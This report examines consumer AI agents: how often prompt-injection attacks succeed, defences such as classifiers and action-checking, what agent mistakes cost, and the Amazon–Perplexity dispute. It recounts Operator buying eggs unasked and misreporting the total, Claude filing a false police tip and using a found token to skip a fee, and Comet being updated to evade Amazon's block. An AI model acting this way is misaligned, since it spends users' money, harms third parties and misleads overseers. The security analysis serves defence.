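Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often when it operated a screen, with a success rate of 4.1 per cent after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and zero with direct connections. If this holds more widely, a shop that offers agents a direct connection makes them safer as well as faster. But Anthropic recorded only five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, too few to be sure of the difference.

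### What repetition does to a small rate

A 1 per cent failure rate would be excellent for an agent in ordinary use, but it is more serious under attack because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The attacker can also choose what a successful attack does, whereas an accidental error is as likely to affect something trivial as something important.

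Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as a screen-operating agent, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would be practically certain to succeed. The actual figure was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, because in some situations all 200 attempts failed.

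A similar test of coding agents shows that a far lower rate can still mislead. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With safeguards, Opus 5 followed only 0.39 per cent of the attacks, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios. A more capable model is not necessarily better at resisting attacks. Fable 5.1, which is newer and more capable than Opus 5, followed 2.05 per cent of the attacks and failed at least once in 18 scenarios.

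These tests are deliberately harsh. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't usually know how their target has set up the agent, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But a criminal can buy a subscription and practise on their own account, although the company that runs the agent may notice. Attacks also carry over between models. Anthropic developed its latest browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and some still worked against later models when the extra safeguards were off.

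An attacker can also try many people once instead of trying one person repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read an email and 1 per cent obey it, the attack works in 100 inboxes. The number of users harmed also depends on how often agents encounter such emails and pages, which none of these tests measure.

### Training the model to refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on simulated attacks and reward them for ignoring the planted instructions. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from its own systems, hired testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to help train the next model.

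Training makes the agent safer without interrupting the user or blocking useful sites. But the model learns from attacks its makers have already found, and they can't list every way to phrase a deceptive instruction. It can therefore fail to recognise a new one that differs from those it was trained on, as the jump in Opus 4.5's rate from 1.4 to 16.7 per cent shows.

### Classifiers for pages and actions

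A classifier is a smaller program that labels text or actions as safe or suspicious. In Claude's browser extension, classifiers called probes scan a page or email before the model acts on it. If a probe finds a likely attack, it warns Claude to be suspicious and, if necessary, to ask the user. In the coding test, Opus 5 failed in 27 scenarios without probes and 11 with them.

Classifiers have much the same weakness as training. David C is especially doubtful of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection entirely. The probes of November 2025 barely helped Opus 4.5 against the stronger attacks of 2026, lowering the attack success rate by less than one percentage point.

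Anthropic added a second classifier that compares each action the agent is about to take with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. If the user asked for a summary of book reviews, an attempt to open their email wouldn't match the request, even if the probe had missed the instruction behind it. Chaikin and Sahib had recommended this kind of check after the attack on Comet. An attacker now has to get past both classifiers as well as the model.

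The check works best when the user asks for something specific. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to go through all of a user's email and do whatever seems necessary, because almost any action could appear to fit that request. But a specific request may not be enough if the attack changes only a detail. The customer who wants to change a delivery address expects the agent to enter one and press "Save", so a classifier would have to notice that the address is wrong.

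### Fewer sites and fewer logins

Companies can also limit where the agent goes. In the August 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated material, and users could withdraw its access to any other site. Anthropic now lets companies restrict the extension to a list of approved sites. OpenAI gave Atlas a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's accounts. It also added a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user watching the agent on sensitive sites.

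Blocking an agent's access to the user's bank account keeps a malicious web page from using the agent to send money from it, but also keeps the agent from paying bills there. An agent that stays logged out can't read an inbox or order with a saved card. Limiting an agent to a list of trusted sites offers less protection than it seems to, because the danger often comes from strangers who write on those sites. The attack on Comet came from a Reddit comment, and every email service delivers messages from strangers.

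Confirmation steps similarly limit the damage, and Anthropic relied heavily on them in 2025. In 2026 it made automatic approval the default, so the classifier now does much of the checking that users used to do.

### Separating the reader from the actor

Some developers mark a page's text as untrusted before passing it to the model. David C cites work by Microsoft in which this made attacks harder. But the model can still treat the text as trusted, because the marks are part of the same input as everything else.

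A stricter approach enforces the boundary with ordinary software outside the model. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista: a model reading something from another person should have no more power than that person. A reviewer on the bookshop's site can't place orders from the customer's account, so a model reading reviews shouldn't be able to either. One model without access to the basket could read the reviews and return only a score from one to five, which ordinary code could pass to a second model that can place orders. An instruction planted in a review might produce a false score, but it couldn't reach the second model, which has access to the card.

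This protection does not depend on whether the model recognises an attack. But it is hard to apply to many useful jobs, because they require the agent both to read text from strangers and to act on the user's behalf. To answer meeting requests, for example, an agent has to read messages from outsiders and write replies that depend on what they said. A system that allowed only fixed replies, such as accepting or declining, would be safer but much less useful. The general-purpose agents that companies advertise are therefore the hardest to protect this way.

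### Advice to companies, and Meta's disclosures

In the NCSC's analysis, David C advises companies to assume that some attacks will succeed, use ordinary software to limit what an agent can do, and keep records that reveal suspicious activity, such as repeated failed actions. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he adds, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which programmers took seriously only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

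The research firm Gartner gave similar advice in January 2026. In *Cautiously Experiment With Microsoft Copilot Computer Use Agents*, Wilson, Goss and colleagues (2026) told business leaders to test Microsoft's agents carefully and judged the experimental and preview versions not ready for broad use. The advice reflects the agents' general immaturity as well as their risks, so it can't show how much security alone held companies back.

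Meta has been less open about Muse than Anthropic has been about Claude. Manic (2026), in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, also notes that Muse's web browsing appears as the user's own activity and that Meta discloses this only in an engineering post. If a page took control of Muse, the agent's actions online might be hard to distinguish from the user's. Muse has more than ten million accounts, and few users are likely to read that post before connecting their email.

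### Security and the number of users

Security concerns slowed the release of at least one product. Anthropic limited its Chrome extension to 1,000 testers in August 2025 and wrote that it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release. It opened a beta to all Max subscribers in November and made the general release in 2026, crediting better defences both times. Anthropic may have had other reasons for waiting, such as the cost of computing, but the published attack success rates fell before each step.

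Competitors were less cautious. Perplexity opened Comet to everyone on 2 October 2025, six weeks after Brave published its attack, and OpenAI launched Atlas later that month. OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, according to Sahib in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, but it kept Atlas on the market after acknowledging that the problem might never go away. This fits the argument that competing companies will build agents even where a tool that only advises would be safer. Anthropic said its security work was urgent partly because rival browser agents were arriving.

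Showing that fear of attacks kept customers away is much harder. The Decoder listed security worries among the reasons for ChatGPT agent's decline, but gave no figure for them. Comet's agent use kept growing after Brave's disclosure in August 2025, according to Yang and colleagues, though new users could have masked the loss of others. Comet became less appealing in March 2026, after the court order over Amazon as well as new attacks, so security may not have been the main cause. Muse then attracted millions of people while prompt injection remained unsolved.

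The restrictions may have put off more users than the fear did. An agent that avoids banks, stays logged out or keeps asking for approval does less of the work that people might want to hand over. Some people who found agents of little use in 2025 were trying products that their makers had deliberately restricted.

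## What does a mistake cost, and who bears it?

Even when nobody is attacking it, an agent can lose its user money by misreading a price or submitting a form the user meant to check first. Whether it is still worth using depends on how much time it saves and how often its mistakes cancel out that saving.

### When delegation pays

Suppose doing a task by hand takes a person time worth *V*. Delegating it always costs *C*, which covers writing the instruction, running the agent and checking the result. There is also a chance, *p*, that a mistake gets past the check and costs a further *L*. On average, delegation pays if *V* is greater than *C* + *pL*, so *p* has to stay below (*V* − *C*)/*L*.

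The table works through two invented tasks for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute.

| | Four-minute shop order | Two-hour coding job |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it by hand | $2.00 | $60 |
| Delegating it | $1.50 | $15 |
| Saving if nothing goes wrong | $0.50 | $45 |
| Cost of a mistake | $20 | $60 |
| Break-even error rate | 2.5% | 75% |

To delegate the order, the customer spends two minutes, worth $1.00, instructing the agent and checking its work, and pays 50 cents to run it. This saves only 50 cents per order, so one $20 mistake cancels the savings from forty orders.

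In the coding job, automatic tests catch the failure, and the programmer discards the agent's work and spends two hours doing the job instead. The agent can fail most of the time and still pay for itself, because the coding job saves 90 times as much as the order, while a mistake in it costs only three times as much as a mistake in the order. This depends heavily on the tests. If a fault that gets past them later costs $900, the agent pays for itself only if such faults occur in no more than 5 per cent of jobs, even if nothing else goes wrong.

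The result for the order also depends on the assumptions. A subscriber who pays nothing extra for each run saves $1.00 and can accept an error rate of up to 5 per cent. But the OSWorld scores above imply that about one in seventeen requests to change a delivery address would fail. At $20 a failure, the average loss is $1.18 per request, which is more than even the subscriber saves.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

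*I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), by the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, describes an early mistake that cost about as much as the one in the table. In February 2025, Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there.

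Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order. It moved on to Instacart, another delivery service, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app notified him of a purchase. Fowler had asked Operator only to find eggs, but it had bought a dozen for $13.19 and added a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and $12.24 in delivery, service and bag fees, for a total of $31.43. It reported the order afterwards and gave the total as $19.68. If the eggs were worth $5.99 to Fowler, he lost about $25, plus the time he spent working out what had happened.

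Another of Operator's mistakes cost Fowler nothing because he checked the result before anything changed in his account. He had asked it to look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at $13 a month. When he looked at the page himself, he saw that Operator had missed a minus sign and the plan was $13 less than the $68 he was paying. He then asked for the full price with taxes and fees, and Operator got it right. It also found that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period, which made the plan a bad deal.

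### A false tip to the police

More recent models also act in ways that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases on real websites, which arose in the company's own tests and work rather than in tasks that customers had given Claude.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting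 anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic's staff had tried to list the dangerous actions in advance, but their list did not include a false witness statement. An ordinary user who tells an agent what not to do will probably leave out more.

The direct harm was small because the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September, more than two months later. Fowler learned of the egg purchase within minutes because his bank sent an alert. Most web forms don't trigger a similar alert, so a mistake can go unnoticed for much longer.

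Claude also submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the final step. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token on a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. But it says the police tip was example text that Claude produced for its task without trying to mislead anyone.

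A list of cases doesn't show how often errors occur, and a test can put a model in situations that customers rarely would, such as on a random page with no real job. Even so, Anthropic has cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

The tip could also have caused losses for people who had nothing to do with the agent. The formula above includes only the user's losses, so an agent can be worth using for its user and still leave others worse off, for example if detectives have to follow up invented sightings.

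### How often agents fail a safety check

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break a safety rule during everyday tasks. Its 100 tasks are based on more than 10 million requests people had made to personal AI assistants. In most tasks, the agent gets a short instruction and a workspace of emails, receipts, calendars and other files, some out of date. The study tested 12 models in five harnesses, for a total of 53,100 runs. The agents worked through typed commands and direct connections to applications and did not operate a screen.

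Most tasks have separate checks for correctness and safety. In one task, the agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment, but it fails a safety check if its reply reveals the entry.

Agents failed at least one safety check in 15.7 per cent of runs. The rate was lowest for GPT-6 Astra, at 9.4 per cent, and highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 24.4 per cent. More capable agents were not always safer. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 58.7 per cent of its attempts, close to Astra's 62.5 per cent, but failed a safety check in 20.6 per cent of runs, more than twice Astra's rate. The harness made little difference.

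Some of these failures would be hard for a user to notice, because the work was otherwise right. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness requirement, 9.9 per cent still failed a safety check.

Koc and colleagues did not measure harm, and some of their safety checks partly test whether an answer is complete. One check requires a plan for picking up a child from school. Agents failed it in 79.5 per cent of runs, but an answer that doesn't mention the pickup also fails. Other failures would clearly cost money, such as the 40.3 per cent of answers in a freight bill task that recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

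The grading is also uncertain. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded most of the runs, and people rechecked a small sample of its decisions. They agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures it marked in that sample, so many of the recorded failures may be false alarms. They also disagreed with 3 of the 84 safety passes. Because passes are far more common than failures, the failures it missed could roughly offset the false alarms.

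If one run in ten led to a $20 mistake, mistakes would cost an average of $2.00 per run, which is more than the 50 cents the agent saves on the four-minute order. At the same error rate, the coding job would still have a net saving of $39. The assumed cost of 50 cents to run the agent is realistic for such tasks, since Koc and colleagues estimate an average of $0.19 per run for GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra.

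An agent that has done a job correctly a few times can still fail at it, so the user may need to keep checking. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1 per cent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8 per cent all three times. Together with its average of 62.5 per cent, these figures imply that after succeeding twice at a task, it failed the third attempt about 9 per cent of the time. Inconsistent grading may explain part of this. Claude Fable 5.1 was much more consistent on Toolathlon, so a few good runs are better evidence of reliability for some jobs than for others.

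### Asking before acting

OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask the user for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including making a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as banks, the agent would stop working unless the user watched the browser. It was also supposed to decline some tasks, such as filling out a job application. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, ChatGPT agent also asked before buying something or sending an email, refused bank transfers, and let the user interrupt and take over the browser at any time.

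Under those rules, Operator should have asked before it bought the eggs. OpenAI told The Washington Post that the agent had made a mistake, and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting ambiguous situations in which the model should ask. This suggests that the model itself had to detect when a confirmation was necessary. If so, the safeguard was least reliable when the model had misinterpreted a request, which is when the user most needed it, because the model may not have detected any reason to ask. Later agents have the same weakness, since *OSWORLD 2.0* lists guessing instead of asking the user among their main faults.

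Ordinary software outside the model can enforce a confirmation more reliably. The browser extension in ClawBench could do this, but only because someone had completed each task beforehand and identified the request to block. When an agent visits an unfamiliar shop, nobody has done that work. Payments are easier to control if they all go through one place, as with the ChatGPT Wallet that American users of Dots have. But this protects the user only if the agent can't also use a card saved with the shop, and it doesn't stop the agent from sending messages or submitting forms.

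Every confirmation also uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. In the four-minute order, one extra minute of questions would cost 50 cents, which is the whole saving. Fowler considered the constant pausing for information one of Operator's biggest limitations. In the internet-plan task, it stopped after 30 seconds because it needed his login. The technology site Futurism quotes another reviewer, Metz, who was willing to watch Operator closely because it was only a test. Metz warned that if people can't trust agents to act alone, they may decide to do the job themselves.

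A confirmation works only if it shows the user the right information. Operator's figure for the eggs was $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. If it had shown Fowler that figure for approval, he could have read it carefully, approved it and still paid $31.43. Showing him the shop's own final total would be safer than showing him the agent's summary.

The same problem affects tasks that end in advice. In one ShellBench task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported its choice. It picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but in 331 runs its only failure was not naming the files it should have. The user could not easily tell these answers from the few wrong ones without searching the files again.

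People sometimes ignore even accurate prompts. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but 70 per cent of warnings about a site's encryption. Some may have read the warning and had good reason to ignore it. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about approving an agent's purchases, but the large difference suggests that people's responses depend heavily on the kind of prompt.

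Skipping the check can be sensible. Suppose checking takes one of the two minutes in the shop order and catches nine mistakes in ten. A customer who catches a mistake places the order by hand for $2.00. On these figures, checking is worth the minute only if the agent gets more than about 3 per cent of orders wrong. If the agent is more reliable than that, the customer does better on average by not checking, but bears the full $20 cost of any mistake. As agents improve, people will have good reason to check them less, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes will go through.

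### Who pays for a wrong purchase

The simplest remedy is to send the item back. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, people who buy goods online generally have 14 days to cancel without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. The right does not cover food that spoils quickly or a hotel room for particular dates, so it would probably not have helped with the eggs and would not help with a holiday booked for the wrong week. American federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so the customer depends on the shop's policy.

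A customer could argue that the agent had no permission to buy. That argument is difficult to make in the United States, where almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under the Act, automated programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A shop could rely on it to insist that the order is valid, although the lawmakers were not thinking of AI models that misunderstand their instructions.

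Card law raises a similar problem. Under the Truth in Lending Act, an American cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. The Act defines this as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Fowler had signed the agent in to an account with a saved card, which looks like authority, and he received the eggs. It is also doubtful whether an AI system counts as another person. A bank could refuse a claim like his on any of these grounds, although it might refund a small amount anyway. Debit cards offer less protection, because the rules generally exclude payments by someone to whom the customer gave the card or code.

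Visa and Mastercard announced payment systems for agents in April 2025. These systems give the agent a substitute for the card number, which lets the customer limit its spending. A $20 limit would have stopped the egg order, and a record of the limit would help a customer prove that an agent had exceeded it. The limit would not help the bookshop's customer if the agent bought the wrong book for $15, because the purchase would be within it.

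The company that makes the agent usually limits its liability. When Operator bought the eggs, OpenAI's terms for American users capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. To get any money, a customer would still have to show that OpenAI owed it. In the reply that Fowler quotes, OpenAI admitted the mistake and described better safeguards, but did not mention a refund.

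A Canadian case suggests how a court might assign responsibility for an agent's mistake. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline responsible. A personal agent acts for the customer, so if a court applied the same reasoning to a mistaken order, the customer would be responsible to the shop and would have to try to recover the money from the agent's maker.

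For small purchases, the legal position may hardly matter. If people value their time at $30 an hour, a $20 refund is not worth more than 40 minutes of forms and phone calls, so many would accept the loss.

An agent's maker could take over that risk by refunding users for the agent's mistakes. If 2.5 per cent of orders went wrong and each mistake cost $20, refunds would average 50 cents per order. For a subscriber who placed forty orders a month, the company would pay $20 in refunds, which is the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus. If the agent got only one order in a thousand wrong, refunds for that subscriber would average 80 cents a month.

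## Do websites and shops let agents in?

Many websites block agents, so even an agent that makes no mistakes cannot place an order on them. These sites often use defences they first built against programs that try stolen passwords, buy up concert tickets or copy whole catalogues.

### How a site recognises a bot

One clue that a visitor is an agent is the network address that comes with every request. A site can usually tell whether the address belongs to a home broadband line or a data centre, and few shoppers browse from data centres. An agent that runs on its maker's machines, as OpenAI's Operator did, therefore looks suspicious from its first request. A browser extension such as Claude in Chrome avoids this problem because it uses the customer's connection.

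Sites also track how visitors type, point and scroll. Zhang and colleagues compared people and agents using the same kind of browser in ClawBench, their test on live websites.

| Signal | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time between keystrokes | 191–271 milliseconds | 3–16 milliseconds |
| Keystrokes less than 20 milliseconds apart | About 1% | 83–100% |
| Continuous mouse movement | Yes | None |
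| Time between clicks | About 6 seconds | About 16 seconds |
| Scrolling | Fine | Coarse |

The agents type far faster than any person, then pause for many seconds while the model generates the next action. A site can detect this pattern without identifying the particular product.

If a visitor looks suspicious, the site may show a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Some versions check the browser in the background instead of showing a puzzle. When a user signs in from an unfamiliar device, the site may also send a code to their phone or email. The agent can enter the code only if it can read the message or ask the user for it.

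These checks detect automation, and an agent is automated even when a real customer has sent it. Suppose the bookshop's customer asks an agent on a remote machine to change their delivery address. The shop sees a login from an unknown computer in a data centre, immediately followed by a new address on an account with a stored card. A thief with a stolen password would do the same, so the shop has good reason to block the change.

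A harness could add random pauses and curved mouse movements to make the agent look human. That would slow the agent down and make it harder for shops to tell customers' agents from criminals' programs.

### What stopped the agents in ClawBench

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 102 failed runs by hand. Bot defences stopped 8 of the 26 (31 per cent), and another 5 got stuck at a login or sign-up page. In 7 runs, the agent did most of the work but stopped before the final submission. The rest mostly involved wrong products, invented details or endless loops, and a few runs had more than one problem. The researchers did not count the blocked runs for all eight models they tested.

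Because there were only 26 runs, the true share of failures caused by bot defences could plausibly be from 14 to 52 per cent. The cause of the login failures is also unclear. On the grocery site Instacart, the agent entered an email address and stopped before reaching the checkout, possibly because of a model error.

People completed all 153 tasks in the same recording set-up, so the sites were probably reacting to something about the agents. However, each agent started with a fresh browser that had no cookies or history, and a browser that a customer had already used on the site would probably attract fewer checks. On the other hand, ClawBench left out tasks that require a code sent to a phone, which is one of the most common obstacles.

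Agents often recognised the obstacle but could not get past it. One task was to find a one-bedroom flat in Toronto on the property site Zillow and apply to rent it. The Chinese model GLM-5 encountered a button that visitors must press and hold to show they are human. It held the button for three seconds, tried to go directly to the rental page, and sent the page artificial touch and mouse signals. None of this worked, so it moved to another property site, where it typed a search and stopped. The attempt took nearly twelve minutes.

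Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 120 browser actions in its failed runs, compared with 64 in its successful ones, partly because agents kept retrying when websites blocked them as bots.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main legal dispute over access concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser. About a year before Amazon went to court, it asked Perplexity to keep its shopping agents off Amazon's site, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Perplexity agreed, but resumed sending them when it released Comet.

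PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of the dispute. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet's agent out of customer accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, without success, and sued in November.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Both forbid entering a computer system without permission. Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering its customers' accounts and disguising the agent as a human shopper. Perplexity denied entering anything, saying that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026).

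On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, barred its agents from Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, according to Mondaq. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains the central point, which is that the customer's permission was not enough if Amazon had refused its own.

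The ban never took effect. Chesney had delayed it for a week, and on 17 March the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The order therefore can't have caused Comet's troubles that spring by cutting off its access to Amazon, although the news may still have discouraged people from using Comet.

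On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction. Chesney had asked whose permission counted, but the appeals judges first asked who had entered Amazon's computers. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that Comet's agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. On these facts, the judges concluded that the user was the visitor and the agent was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

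They also used this reasoning to set aside the precedent Chesney had relied on. In that case, Facebook had won against Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site. The court had focused on permission and assumed that Power Ventures was the one entering.

The judges also worried about customers. The anti-hacking law carries criminal penalties, and under Amazon's reading of it, people might commit a crime by using an AI browser. The judges wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

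Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the ruling leaves open

The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two anti-hacking laws on the facts it had seen. The case went back to the lower court. The judges said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

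Ropes & Gray warn that courts may treat agents differently if they run on their maker's machines. When one of OpenAI's Dots or ChatGPT's remote browser visits a shop, the request comes from a machine that the customer does not own. An agent in the customer's own browser may therefore be the safest design under the anti-hacking laws, but if it is hijacked, it can reach the accounts the customer is logged in to.

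The judges also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ persuaded the same appeals court that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not unauthorised access. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended on the finding that only users' browsers contacted Amazon, so new evidence on that point could change the outcome.

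If the customer counts as the visitor, the customer may be breaking Amazon's terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Comet's users. Suing shoppers would be bad for business, but threatening to close their accounts might stop many of them from using Comet on the site.

The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve agents. It removed a court order against Perplexity, but Amazon can still block agents by technical means. On 20 September, twelve days after Meta launched Muse, Amazon began blocking it. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's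 agents too.

### What shops stand to lose

Amazon gives several reasons for keeping Muse out. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself, seems to store customers' login details and skips the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Amazon also compares agents with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

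Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon disputes this and says it is concerned about a "degraded shopping experience", FindLaw reports.

The two explanations overlap. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, roughly 9 per cent of its total revenue, according to its annual report. Brands pay to appear above other search results because shoppers look there. If an agent goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle, brands have less reason to pay, and Amazon learns less about what else the customer might have bought.

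A shop usually bears the loss when a thief pays online with a stolen card number, so relaxing its bot checks to admit agents could be expensive. Wrong orders also cost money. Suppose the bookshop earns $3 on a normal order and loses $9 on a returned one. If one agent order in twenty is returned because the agent chose the wrong book, the average profit per agent order falls from $3.00 to $2.40.

But an agent may also bring customers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere. Goswami (2026) reports in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Shopify, which provides online shops for other businesses, welcomed Muse in the same week that Amazon banned it. Shopify earns more when its merchants sell more, and does not run a rival marketplace that depends on shoppers browsing.

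Walmart also sells advertising on its site, yet it admits approved agents within limits that customers set, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Advertising alone therefore doesn't explain whether a retailer admits agents. Walmart sells less online than Amazon and may have more to gain from shoppers who start their search elsewhere.

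### Instant Checkout

OpenAI's Instant Checkout tested whether agents would bring shops extra sales. It let people buy a product inside ChatGPT without visiting the shop's website. OpenAI announced the feature in September 2025 with Etsy and Shopify as partners and charged merchants a "small fee", according to Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on "Buy in ChatGPT"*. Walmart joined in October, promising that customers could "simply chat and buy" (Walmart, 2025).

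From November, Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. Their conversion rate, the share of interested shoppers who bought, was a third of the rate for products that sent ChatGPT's users to Walmart's own site. Daniel Danker, the executive in charge, called the experience "unsatisfying", according to Search Engine Land.

The comparison was uncontrolled. Walmart may have offered different kinds of products through each route, and people who click through to a shop may already be closer to buying. A second figure supports the same conclusion but is harder to check. *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, puts the conversion rate of OpenAI's buy button below 1 per cent, against an industry average of 3 to 4 per cent.

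OpenAI confirmed in March 2026 that it was closing Instant Checkout. Few merchants had joined, and OpenAI had not built a way to collect sales tax across US states, according to The Keyword. ChatGPT now helps people find and compare products and sends them to the retailer to pay.

Merchants stayed in ChatGPT but wanted more control. Walmart planned to bring its own assistant, Sparky, into the chat. Etsy began building an app because it expected more control over what customers see than Instant Checkout's fixed template allowed, a spokesperson told Modern Retail (2026). Sephora's planned app includes its loyalty programme, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

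With Instant Checkout, the shopper still chose the product and pressed the button, so it was not a browser agent. But it removed the obstacles described above, because the shops had agreed to take part and no CAPTCHA blocked the purchase. Even so, shoppers bought less often through it than on Walmart's own site.

### Signed requests and payment permissions

Shops that want to admit some agents need a way to recognise them. Browsers send a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the program, but any program can copy it. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The agent's maker keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the shop uses the public key to confirm who sent it.

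OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT agent in 2025, so it has worked in a consumer product. A signature identifies the company behind the agent, but it doesn't show that the customer approved a purchase or that the agent understood the request.

Identifying an agent also makes it easier to block. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon block Comet's agent. Manic notes that Muse's browsing appears as the user's own activity. As long as large shops use identification mainly to keep agents out, agent makers have a reason not to identify their agents, and shops then have a reason to treat all unidentified automation as hostile. Walmart's approach could change this, because an agent has to identify itself to be approved.

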